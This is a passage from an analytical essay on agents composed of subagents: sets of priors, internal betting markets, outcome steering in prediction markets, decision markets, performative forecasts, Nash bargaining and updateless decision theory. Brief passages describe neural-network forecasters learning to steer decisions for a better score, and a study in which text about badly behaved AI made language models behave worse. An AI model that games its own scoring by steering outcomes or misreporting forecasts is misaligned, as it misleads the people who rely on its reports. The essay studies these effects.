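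Using sets of priors can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers a policy whose effect in a study is equally likely to be −2 or +2. Its effect elsewhere could differ from the study's by up to 1. The decision maker isn't sure by how much, but believes that the average effect elsewhere is zero, so every prior in the set gives the policy an expected value of zero before the study. If the study shows −2, the worst prior gives an expected effect of −3, and if it shows +2, the worst prior gives +1. These average −1, so someone who judges by the worst case values the policy at zero now but expects to value it at −1 on average after the study. Lim shows that this can't happen if the set allows doubts about the unobserved part to vary separately for each thing the data might reveal. The museum's range meets this condition because it runs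 from 0.2 to 0.9 whatever the letters contain.

The two readings predict different behaviour. Suppose the museum has to choose between a plaque that blames poison and one that blames fever, and it is exactly indifferent at a probability of 0.55. If the museum had that precise probability, it would choose the poison plaque once a donor added £1 to that plaque's value. Under the rule DiGiovanni favours, an agent prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher expected value under every probability in the agent's set. Ana and Ben would still disagree about which plaque is better after the £1 donation, so the museum would consider either plaque acceptable and could choose for some other reason.

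So if the agent follows a policy with fixed weights, the mixture describes its behaviour correctly and the set does not. But the weights are each subagent's share of control, which isn't evidence about how the lord died. It seems reasonable to use 0.55 to predict what the museum will do while denying that the letters support 0.55 over 0.27.

### Trading control without a bet

Ana and Ben can still make deals when they have nothing to bet on. Suppose the museum must decide what to put on the plaque and what to teach visiting schoolchildren. Given her beliefs, Ana values getting her way at 10 for the plaque and 2 for the lessons. Given his, Ben values it at 2 for the plaque and 10 for the lessons. If they toss a coin for each decision, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If Ana decides about the plaque and Ben about the lessons, each gets 10.

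This deal needs no evidence about the lord and leaves their weights equal. A policy that adds up their values with equal weights would make the same choices. The museum would then give poison as the cause of death on its plaque and fever in its lessons for children, so a visitor who tried to work out the probability it assigns to poisoning would get one answer from the plaque and another from the lessons.

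## Parts that win bets by steering the outcome

Once Ana controls the museum's plaque, she can win any bet about what will be written on it. Most of the bets discussed so far were about events no subagent could change, such as rain and coin tosses. But an agent also acts, and a subagent that controls some of the agent's actions can win influence without predicting better than the others.

### Three ways to win by acting

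The simplest way to steer the outcome of a bet is to cause the event one has bet on. In April 2026, French authorities were investigating a suspected case near a Paris airport, where a single weather sensor settled bets on the city's temperature. Euronews (2026) reported that the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. Someone who had bet on more than 21°C, when the consensus was 18°C, made almost €30,000. NPR (2026) reported that the French weather service had filed a complaint about possible tampering. People online suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

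Stronger evidence comes from bets on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over a five-minute period. Someone who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied these bets on the betting site Polymarket and flagged as suspicious the tenth of periods with the most lopsided trading in the final ten seconds. When that trading went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close, the favoured side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A group of 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, gained $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the rest. Dai, Jia and Yu identified these accounts by their profits, so they can't be sure what the owners intended. But people who were simply good at forecasting Bitcoin should have made money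 in the other periods too.

A subagent can also make the world predictable only to itself. Suppose X has the agent set an alarm to ring only on certain days, chosen by a long calculation that only X has done. Every subagent can see the settings, but the others give the alarm a 50% chance of ringing each day, while X is certain. If influence shifts by Bayes' rule, X's influence relative to theirs doubles every day and is about 1,000 times larger after ten days, even though the alarm is of no use to the agent. Making the world dull wouldn't give X this advantage, because the others could predict it just as easily.

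Finally, a subagent can choose tests on which a rival does badly. This requires no secrets or false reports of its beliefs.

### A food stall with two sites

Suppose X and Y are the parts of an agent that runs a food stall, and both want it to make money. Every morning the stall goes to either the harbour or the square, and X and Y bet on whether it will sell out.

| | True chance of selling out | X's forecast | Y's forecast |
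| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Square | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At the harbour, a sell-out multiplies Y's influence relative to X's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and any other day multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The logarithm of Y's relative influence therefore changes by an average of

0.5 × ln 1.8 + 0.5 × ln 0.2 = −0.51

per day. If they start with equal influence and the stall sells out on five of the first ten days, X ends up with about 165 times as much influence as Y. At the square, Y would win by the same margin. X and Y are equally good forecasters, so the winner is whichever of them chooses the site.

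X expects its log lead over Y to grow by 0.51 a day at the harbour and 0.37 a day at the square, so it will prefer the harbour if it wants to overtake Y quickly, even if it doesn't suspect that it is wrong about the square. Y has little reason to object, because it expects to gain 0.37 a day on X at the harbour.

Now suppose that selling out is worth an extra $100, and that the square costs $20 a day while the harbour is free. When X and Y have equal influence, the agent's mixture prior gives a 70% chance of selling out at either site, so the harbour has the higher expected profit. If the stall always went to the site with the higher expected profit under the mixture prior, it would move to the square once X's share of influence passed 75%. Y would then start winning, and the stall would return to the harbour when X's share fell below 75%, so neither could take over permanently.

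If X controls the choice, it can keep the stall at the harbour for ten days, win more than 99% of the influence, and then sign a ten-year lease on the square. X expects the lease to add $20 a day to profits, but it will reduce them by $20 a day.

X could not have won this way if Y had been right about both sites, because a subagent that is right everywhere gains influence on average from every test on which a rival disagrees with it. The most X could do against Y is choose only tests on which they agree, which would leave their influence unchanged. That might be enough for X if it is already in charge.

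X's success at the harbour also gives it more influence over forecasts for the square, just as Ana's success with the weather gave her more influence over the forecast of the medieval lord's death. Here too, another subagent that shared X's view of the harbour and Y's view of the square would have helped. If it had started with the same influence as X, the agent's forecast for the square would have stayed near 70% instead of approaching 90%, and the lease would have looked no better than staying at the harbour.

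### Scoring forecasts by the action taken

The weight-shifting rule in *Servant of Many Masters* scores what each subagent predicted given the actions the agent took, so a subagent can't win just by causing the event it bet on. If X predicts that the stall will be at the harbour and then takes it there, X gains nothing, because the rule treats the site as given. If X has the stall give its food away at noon, Y will also predict, given that action, that the food will be gone by evening.

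The protection depends on how fully the rule describes the action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how good lunch would be at each nearby restaurant, without specifying a dish. A forecaster can still influence the meal, for example by predicting that the professor won't enjoy it, which makes the professor more likely to order a cheap dish. Similarly, if the agent records only that the stall went to the harbour, X could win a bet that the stall won't sell out by making the agent rude to customers.

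Scoring by action doesn't stop X from profiting from the alarm, because only X knows what will follow the action that everyone sees. In a voluntary market, the other subagents could protect themselves by accepting X's price or refusing to bet on alarms. They can't do this under the weight-shifting rule, which scores them on everything the agent observes.

It doesn't protect Y at the harbour either, because X's and Y's forecasts were already conditional on the site.

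In the theorem, no party controls an action, and the agent already knows what each party believes. Steering becomes a problem when subagents control actions, or when the agent relies on forecasts they can misreport.

### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to make decisions in 1999. His decision market has a separate market for each possible action, in which traders forecast what will happen if the decision maker takes that action. The decision maker then takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the other actions.

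The cancelled bets give traders a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market was already right about B. The expert does better by raising A's forecast to 70% and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, and the market pays the expert for improving A's forecast. Nobody checks the false forecast for B, because B isn't hired.

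A single expert can have the same incentive. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example in 2010 in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expert's expected log score is −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second. This halves the chance of a good outcome, but the expert's expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

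Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest reporting the best strategy for every forecast if and only if every action has some chance of being taken. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the manager will never hire B. Two experts who disagree only about B can then swap reports without changing what either earns, so honesty can't be strictly better for both.

To show that it is sufficient, they divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If action a has probability d(a) and an honest forecast for it would earn s(a) on average, the expert expects

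sum over actions of d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = sum over actions of s(a)

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert can't gain by changing them. This assumes that experts care only about their average earnings and consider one forecast at a time. An expert who trades repeatedly might mislead the others and profit from their mistakes later.

### What the randomness costs

The decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. The less often this happens, the more an expert can gain or lose by forecasting that action's outcome. Suppose the expert moves A's forecast from 60% to 70%, and the manager pays by the log score. Without scaling, the expert gains 0.15 if A finishes on time and loses 0.29 otherwise. If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, these amounts are scaled up 100 times, to a gain of 15 or a loss of 29, although the average payment is still 0.02.

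A limited budget therefore sets a minimum amount of randomness. Suppose there are four candidates, the largest possible payment for each is $1,000 before scaling, and the manager has $50,000. Each candidate then needs at least a 2% chance of being hired, so the favourite can have at most a 94% chance. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer isn't credible. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for a way to avoid these problems.

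Sending the stall to the square at random on 1% of days would do little for Y, whose log influence relative to X's would still fall by an average of 0.50 a day. To correct this, the agent would have to count each day at the square 100 times. A single day there would then either raise Y's relative log influence by 161 or lower it by 59, and either change would give one of them practically all the influence. Tossing a fair coin every morning would keep the two level on average without counting any day more than once, but the stall would pay an average of $10 a day in rent.

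### Competition between forecasters

To get honest forecasts without random choices, Hudson proposes giving each forecaster its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If a predictable action raises everybody's score equally, nobody gains by steering towards it. The decision maker also believes the most favourable forecast for each action.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose a second forecaster honestly gives the first action a 50% chance, and the decision maker takes that action even though the first forecaster lies and claims 20%. The liar's expected score is then −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 relative to its rival. Hudson proves that among rules that don't favor particular actions, outcomes or forecasters, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee that the decision maker finds the best action.

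Hudson also trained small neural networks to make forecasts in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. When the networks could gain by steering the choice, they became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which X and Y don't. Zero-sum scoring wouldn't help them either, because shares of influence are already zero-sum. X gains at the harbour because only its lead over Y matters. Hudson leaves open how to prove a similar result for forecasters with different information. In one variant of the experiment, the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network, and the networks didn't become manipulative, but this is weak evidence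 about subagents with very different priors.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A forecast can itself affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers react to the number, so if the newspaper publishes p, the true probability becomes

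p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, meaning that each is correct once the newspaper publishes it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same average log score, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the calm outcome to the panic.

The forecaster may also do better with a forecast that isn't self-fulfilling. Suppose 60% is the only self-fulfilling forecast, and each extra percentage point in the forecast makes the event a quarter of a point more likely. Under the quadratic score, another standard rule that normally rewards honesty, the best report is 65%, although the event then has only a 61% chance. The forecaster exaggerates because the expected score is better for events with chances closer to 0% or 100%. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that exact honesty is almost never optimal when forecasts affect outcomes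 in ways like this. They also show that market prices come close to self-fulfilling forecasts if every trader has only a small share of the market. A subagent with a large share could distort the price more.

Even when the price is self-fulfilling, the same set of subagents can end up with different priors, depending on how much influence each starts with. Suppose someone has an optimistic part that always expects a 90% chance of passing an exam and a pessimistic part that always expects 10%. If their combined forecast, weighted by influence, is above 50%, the person studies and has a 90% chance of passing. If it is lower, the person gives up and has a 10% chance. Whichever part starts with more influence will probably take over, and its forecasts will be accurate. But this doesn't show which part would have been right if the other had started with more influence.

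In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment didn't involve betting, but it shows that predictions about an agent can help cause the behavior they predict.

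People can also exploit such effects deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes how firms can use their predictions to steer people towards more profitable behaviour. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses simulations to study when a rich, biased minority of traders can keep a price wrong for a time, and raises the concern that election prices might influence voters. If an agent acts on its own forecasts, a rich subagent could similarly distort those forecasts to influence what the agent does.

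### Traders who bid for control

Some researchers have designed models in which internal traders both bet and control actions. In one sketched by AI researcher Richard Ngo, traders bet on what the agent will observe, bid in an auction to control its actions for a limited time, and spend money on votes about what the agent should value. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They also pay for the computation they use, so traders that do similar calculations have a reason to merge.

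In this model, traders that predict or act well gain a say over goals. Ngo presents it as a rough toy model and proves nothing about it, and readers raised several objections that match the problems above. One was that a trader could buy control of an action and also bet on the result to make extra money. Another was that traders would create chaos that only they could predict, like X's alarm. The auction limits this somewhat, because X would have to outbid the others for long enough to set the alarm, but the winnings might easily cover the price.

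The objection Ngo discussed most was that a rich trader could vote to reward something easy, collect the reward and stay rich forever. He replied that other traders could collect the same reward, so they would bid more for control of the agent's actions. The rich trader would then have to choose something that only it could do. He also suggested making each extra vote count for less. Other traders could still earn money by predicting observations. The rich trader might try to prevent this by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens, but most of the others would vote against that, so it would work only for a trader that already had much of the wealth.

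Ngo's critic wasn't fully convinced, because a trader with most of the money could choose an easy task and keep outbidding the others, even if they could do it just as well. The critic thought the only real remedies were to try other actions at random or give money to other traders at random. Ngo didn't want to rule the problem out completely, because he thinks something similar happens to people who join a cult and then look for evidence that it is right. This seems a fair description of people, but it also means the model doesn't guarantee that the richest trader is the most accurate.

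### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids some of these problems by paying hypotheses for rewards instead of predictions. The agent faces a series of decisions, and for each one, many hypotheses recommend an action and promise a reward. The promised reward is the hypothesis's bid for control, and it can't exceed the hypothesis's wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the promised amount and keeps the reward the agent actually receives.

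A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 therefore loses 0.4 each time it wins. If it starts with a wealth of 2, it can no longer afford its usual bid after three wins. A hypothesis whose rewards match its promises on average can stay in control.

At the food stall, Y would promise $90 a day at the harbour and deliver $50, while X would promise $70 at the square and deliver $30. Each would lose $40 for every day it was in control, and a hypothesis that promised $50 at the harbour could outlast them. X couldn't gain by setting the alarm, because the alarm brings no reward. X also couldn't keep a rival from being tested, because a rival with enough money could take control by promising more.

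The algorithm pays every hypothesis a small allowance so that each gets repeated chances. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the combined amount paid to all hypotheses each round tends to zero. In one example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. With no other income, the second hypothesis could afford a bid of 0.5 after four rounds, but the tenth would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. As with logical induction, the guarantee concerns the long run and may be of little use in practice.

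This design doesn't rely on randomness. Oesterheld and his two co-authors discuss a choice between an option that always pays 0.5 and one that pays 1 if the agent is going to choose the first option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the 0.5 seems to miss out on another 0.5 every time, so it has high regret by the usual measure. But it would get nothing if it switched, and their agent learns to take the 0.5. They reject the idea that rationality requires randomising to reduce regret, because randomising can lower the rewards the agent actually gets.

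Their theory considers only the reward from the current decision, so it doesn't deal with a hypothesis that steers the agent towards future decisions that favour that hypothesis. It also assumes a single reward, so subagents with different goals would first have to agree on whose reward counts. The agent ends up with estimates of reward instead of a prior. The theory's inventors ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would also produce coherent probabilities, as logical induction does.

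### When influence stops being a sign of accuracy

A subagent's influence is good evidence of its accuracy only if it earned that influence on questions whose answers it couldn't change and its rivals had a fair chance to predict. Those questions must also cover the actions the agent now has to choose between. X's record from the harbour meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it doesn't cover whether to sign a lease on the square.

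We can check whether a subagent profits from steering by comparing its winnings with what it earns when it can't steer. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute bets on an average price. The average was soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds had only about a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Accounts selected for high profits usually do less well later, but the bursts of trading also largely disappeared, which suggests most of the earlier profits came from steering.

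Winning a bet by steering the outcome can still show that a subagent is good at getting things done. If one part of a writer bets that the book will be finished by June and then gets the writer to finish it, the writer has some reason to give that part more control over the working day. But the win doesn't show that the part can predict how many copies the book will sell. An agent could keep separate records of what its parts achieve and how well they predict events outside their control, and use only the prediction record to set the weights in its mixture prior.

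## Nash bargaining in place of bets

The parts of an agent could divide influence by agreement instead of winning it from one another. The Nash bargaining solution, economists' best-known model of a fair agreement, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Parts that bargain this way before the evidence arrives will often still agree to bet. To avoid bets, they have to guarantee each part a minimum or bargain again after the evidence is in.

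### The product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and have to settle on one. What each gets if they fail to agree is called the disagreement point. If a deal gives them expected utilities u_1 and u_2, and disagreement gives them d_1 and d_2, the Nash solution is the deal that maximises

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

among the deals that leave neither worse off than disagreement. Without that restriction, a deal that hurt both of them could win, because two losses also have a positive product.

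In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values what he gets at 20 and what he gives up at 8, so he gains 12. Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, and the product of their gains is 60.

Maximising the sum of their gains would require a common scale of utility. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by 20, his preferences would stay the same, but the sum would now be largest if Bill gave Jack everything he owned and got nothing back. The product of their gains would be 20 times as large for every deal, so the same deal would still maximise it. This makes the product useful for subagents, because there may be no way to compare how much one part cares about painting with how much another cares about medicine.

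Nash proved that only this solution meets a short list of conditions. The lecture notes *Bargaining* give four:

- No other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the parties' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- Changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

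We can see why these conditions are enough by choosing units in which each party gains 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. No available deal can have total gains above 2, because some lottery between it and the first deal would then have a product above 1, which is the largest possible. We can therefore add imaginary deals until the options are symmetrical, without letting any total exceed 2. The parties then choose the deal that gives each of them 1, by the first two conditions, and they still choose it when the imaginary deals are removed, by the last condition.

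Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, notes that economists have long criticised the last condition. Suppose two people who value money linearly split $100. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. If a new rule caps the first person's share at $50, the Nash solution stays the same, although the first person now gets the most they could and the second gets only half of the most they could. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives both the same fraction of their best possible gain, which here means about $33 for the first person and $67 for the second.

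### Bargaining before and after the evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob, who disagree about the colour of their cake, get nothing unless they agree on instructions for the robot. The Nash solution is then the option with the largest product of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The product is 27 × 27 = 729 for the bet, 20 × 20 = 400 for always halving the cake, and 29 × 18 = 522 for giving a red cake to Alice and halving a green one, so the Nash solution is the bet.

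A Nash bargain is Pareto optimal, so if the parties make it before seeing the evidence, it must follow the weight-shifting rule in *Servant of Many Masters*. The bargain determines only the starting weights, which the theorem does not specify. Each party's starting weight is inversely proportional to its gain, and Alice and Bob have equal gains, so they start with equal weights.

If they wait until the robot has seen the cake, they have nothing left to bet on. Giving all the cake to one of them would make the Nash product zero, so they halve it whatever its colour. Each gives up the extra 7 they would have expected from the bet, but neither risks going without cake.

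They could also bet but guarantee the loser a minimum utility, as the robot did when the loser was free to leave, by sometimes halving the cake. With a minimum of f, each of them has an expected utility of 27 − 0.35f before the bet is settled, so raising the minimum by one unit lowers that expectation by about a third of a unit.

Garrabrant's reading of Kelly betting as a bargain between the selves who will see heads and tails leads to another compromise. He weights each self by its probability. If he has $100, thinks heads is 60% likely and stakes x dollars on it at even odds, the weighted product is

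(100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4

The product is largest at x = 20, the Kelly stake. Staking the full $100 would maximise his expected wealth, but the self who saw tails would have nothing, so the product would be zero.

In the cake example, the same idea leads to a bargain among four parties: Alice if the cake is red, Alice if it is green, Bob if it is red, and Bob if it is green. Each party is weighted by the probability that person gives to that colour. Under the resulting bargain, if the cake is red, the robot gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and otherwise splits it equally between her and Bob, which is worth 27 to Alice and 6 to Bob on average.

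| Arrangement | Alice's utility after red | Bob's utility after red | What each expects beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice and Bob bargain beforehand | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Their four possible selves bargain beforehand | 27 | 6 | 24.9 |
| They bet with a guaranteed minimum of 10 | 25 | 10 | 23.5 |
| They bargain after seeing the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the two people were sharing money that they valued linearly, a bargain between them would give all of it to whoever was right. A bargain among the four selves would split it 90 to 10, as Bayes' rule does. So how much the parties bet depends on who counts as a party, as well as on when they bargain.

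### Fallbacks, threats and lies

It isn't obvious what the disagreement point should be for parts of one mind, which can't walk away from each other. For players in a game, the lecture notes use the most that each can guarantee whatever the other does. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2006) doesn't take the disagreement point as given. Under suitably extended versions of Nash's conditions, the parties choose a deal and a reference point together, picking the pair that maximizes the product of each party's gain from the reference point to the deal. For the cake, the reference point would be to give it to whoever guessed wrong, which is worth 3 to each party. The deal would still be the bet, which gives each party a gain of 24 and a product of 24 × 24 = 576.

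*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* points out that the parties have a reason to exaggerate their fallbacks. Suppose Alice falsely convinces Bob that without a deal she would get 25 and he would get nothing. The bet then scores (27 − 25) × 27 = 54, while giving her all of a red cake and half of a green one scores (29 − 25) × 18 = 72. Her lie raises her expected utility from 27 to 29 and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18.

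A party might also threaten to make disagreement worse for the other side. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where threats can matter. For example, a part of someone's mind that could ruin their concentration might demand more influence in return for not doing so.

Bob gains by lying that red and green are equally likely, as he did when the starting weights were equal. If both get nothing without a deal, the lie turns the Nash solution into a lottery. With probability 3/4, the robot halves a red cake and gives Bob a green one, and otherwise it carries out the original bet. Bob expects 28.5 by his real beliefs, while Alice expects only 20.25. But neither can gain by claiming to want everything ten times as much, because the solution doesn't depend on the scale of their utilities.

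### Updateless decision theory

Abram Demski has used Nash bargaining to fix a problem with updateless decision theory, or UDT. A UDT agent considers plans that specify an action for every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its original prior. It then follows that plan even if another action would look better after updating.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates this with a perfect predictor called Omega, which tosses a coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 every week, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week. A UDT agent therefore keeps paying every week, even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will never get anything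 back.

Demski suspects that many people would start to feel foolish after a hundred weeks. He suggests treating heads and tails as parties to a bargain, in which tails might make some sacrifices for heads but not unlimited ones. He admits that this doesn't fit the example well, because tails only loses by paying and would need to get something in return as part of a larger bargain.

An imaginary critic in the essay says that a UDT agent makes such sacrifices only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski replies that the reason is only as good as the prior. An agent that needs to learn about the world has to start with a broad prior, which will include some very strange possibilities. In one of his examples, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who reward it for having the right policy on Earth. If the rewards are large enough, the agent will do what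 the lizards want even when it knows it is on Earth.

### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the suggestion into a definite rule. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and will find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If only the actual world counts, the best plan is to make whatever humans turn out to value. Its expected value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

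But people might also care about what the AI would have done if they had held the other values. Someone who loves puppies might, for example, care about puppies in a detailed simulation of the rainbow-lovers' world. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people give both worlds equal weight, the values are as follows.

| Plan | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Expected value |
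| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent will always make rainbows, even if it quickly becomes certain that humans value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is the outcome for an agent that updates on the evidence, which here is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Any plan that improves on this for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so the AI stays at the disagreement point and makes whatever people turn out to value. This lowers its expected value by 5 but prevents it from ignoring puppies.

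In other cases the hypotheses can gain by trading. Suppose rainbows are three times as easy to make in the puppy-lovers' world, and puppies are three times as easy to make in the rainbow-lovers' world. If the AI makes rainbows in the puppy-lovers' world and puppies in the rainbow-lovers' world, the two hypotheses get 270 and 300 instead of 90 and 100, so Nash bargaining selects this plan. The puppy-lovers would then live in a world full of rainbows, just as Bob can end up without cake. Geometric UDT guarantees each hypothesis a minimum total across both worlds, but not a minimum in the world people actually live in.

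### A fair prior in place of an honest one

The Nash solution is Pareto optimal, so it maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and contrasts it with the honest prior, which represents what the agent believes. He thinks an honest prior can lead the agent to ignore the correct hypothesis about human values despite overwhelming evidence for it, while a fair prior can't.

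In the original example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of p, where 90p = 100(1 − p), so p is about 0.53. At any lower probability the agent would always make rainbows, and at any higher one it would always make puppies. At that probability it is indifferent among all the plans in the table, so the bargain is only one of several equally good plans under the fair prior.

If rainbows were worth 300 instead of 100, the fair prior for puppies would rise to about 0.77, even though nobody would have learned anything about what humans value. The fair prior therefore depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. An agent that bargains this way acts on a single prior, but that prior is not the agent's opinion about what humans value.

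### Objections to Geometric UDT

Demski points out that a pair of exactly opposed hypotheses can block every deal. Suppose the AI also considers it possible that humans love teapots and possible that they hate them just as much. Any plan that changes the number of teapots is worse under one of these hypotheses, and a plan that leaves the number alone gives a gain of zero under both. The product of the gains is then zero for every permitted plan, so the AI has no reason to make even the trade that triples the values of puppies and rainbows.

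One could leave out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain, but still not allow it to lose. This would allow the trade between puppies and rainbows. But if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any change is worse for some hypothesis, so no deal is possible. Demski thinks this will often happen with machine learning, where the range of hypotheses can be very broad. He suggests that the agent might then need to limit bargaining to a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values.

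The result also depends on how we divide the hypotheses. If two parties split $100 that they value linearly, each gets $50. If we count the second party as two identical parties that both benefit from the same share, the product becomes x × (100 − x)², and the first party gets about $33. Demski weights each hypothesis by its probability to avoid this, so splitting a hypothesis in two doesn't change its total weight.

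This works for identical copies, but it doesn't help if we combine hypotheses that disagree. If we treat "humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal odds" as one hypothesis, there is no second party to bargain with, and the AI goes back to always making rainbows. Someone has to decide which differences deserve separate representation, much as they would have to decide how to count the subagents before dividing money equally among them.

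A critic in the comments argued that the AI was right to make only rainbows, because rainbows give more value and there is no point in finding out which world is real if it makes no difference under either set of values. Demski replied that people who are unsure of their true values want the AI to satisfy those values, whichever they are, and that they know Geometric UDT serves them better.

That isn't correct with these payoffs. If people value rainbows, always making them is worth 200, while Geometric UDT achieves only 100. Demski's reply would work if people cared only about the actual world, but then ordinary UDT would also have given the right answer. He later granted that the usual case for having an AI learn our values assumes that those values aren't nosy, meaning that they don't extend to other possible worlds. The critic seems right about expected value. Geometric UDT is better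 understood as insurance, since it lowers the average payoff by 5 but rules out a complete loss. That may be worthwhile for someone who doesn't trust the 50% figure.

### Hypotheses that arrive late

A bargain can include only the possibilities that someone has thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent that commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed it. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start and switches to whichever plan, of those still available, is best under that prior.

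They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and someone who can predict her perfectly. If the predictor expects her to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves, so she commits to daring. Then the predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and always dare. She loses 10 if they crash and 1 if she swerves. An open-minded Alice swerves if she now thinks she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability above 1/10.

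But a normal predictor who foresees this can dare in order to make her consider the idea. Alice then loses 1, whereas a stubborn Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best plan under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept the exploitation.

Internal markets have the same problem with newcomers, since a subagent that starts with no influence never gets any, however well it predicts. For it to have influence, the others would have to give it a share, as if it had been there from the start. They would also have a reason to invent newcomers that agreed with them, like the predictor who dares in order to change Alice's mind.

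### Coalitions that don't merge

In Geometric UDT, the parties make one bargain that covers every future situation. Richard Ngo, whose model of traders bidding for control had a similar aim, doubts that real subagents can foresee enough to make such a bargain. He thinks they should bargain over procedures for making decisions instead, an approach he calls coalitional agency.

In Ngo's example, two people each value cake linearly and want to create a single agent to serve them both. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it. They could toss a coin to decide whom it serves, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. The rule "I cut, you choose" gives each person a reason to follow it even without trusting the other. For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests markets, auctions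 and votes like those in his model of traders.

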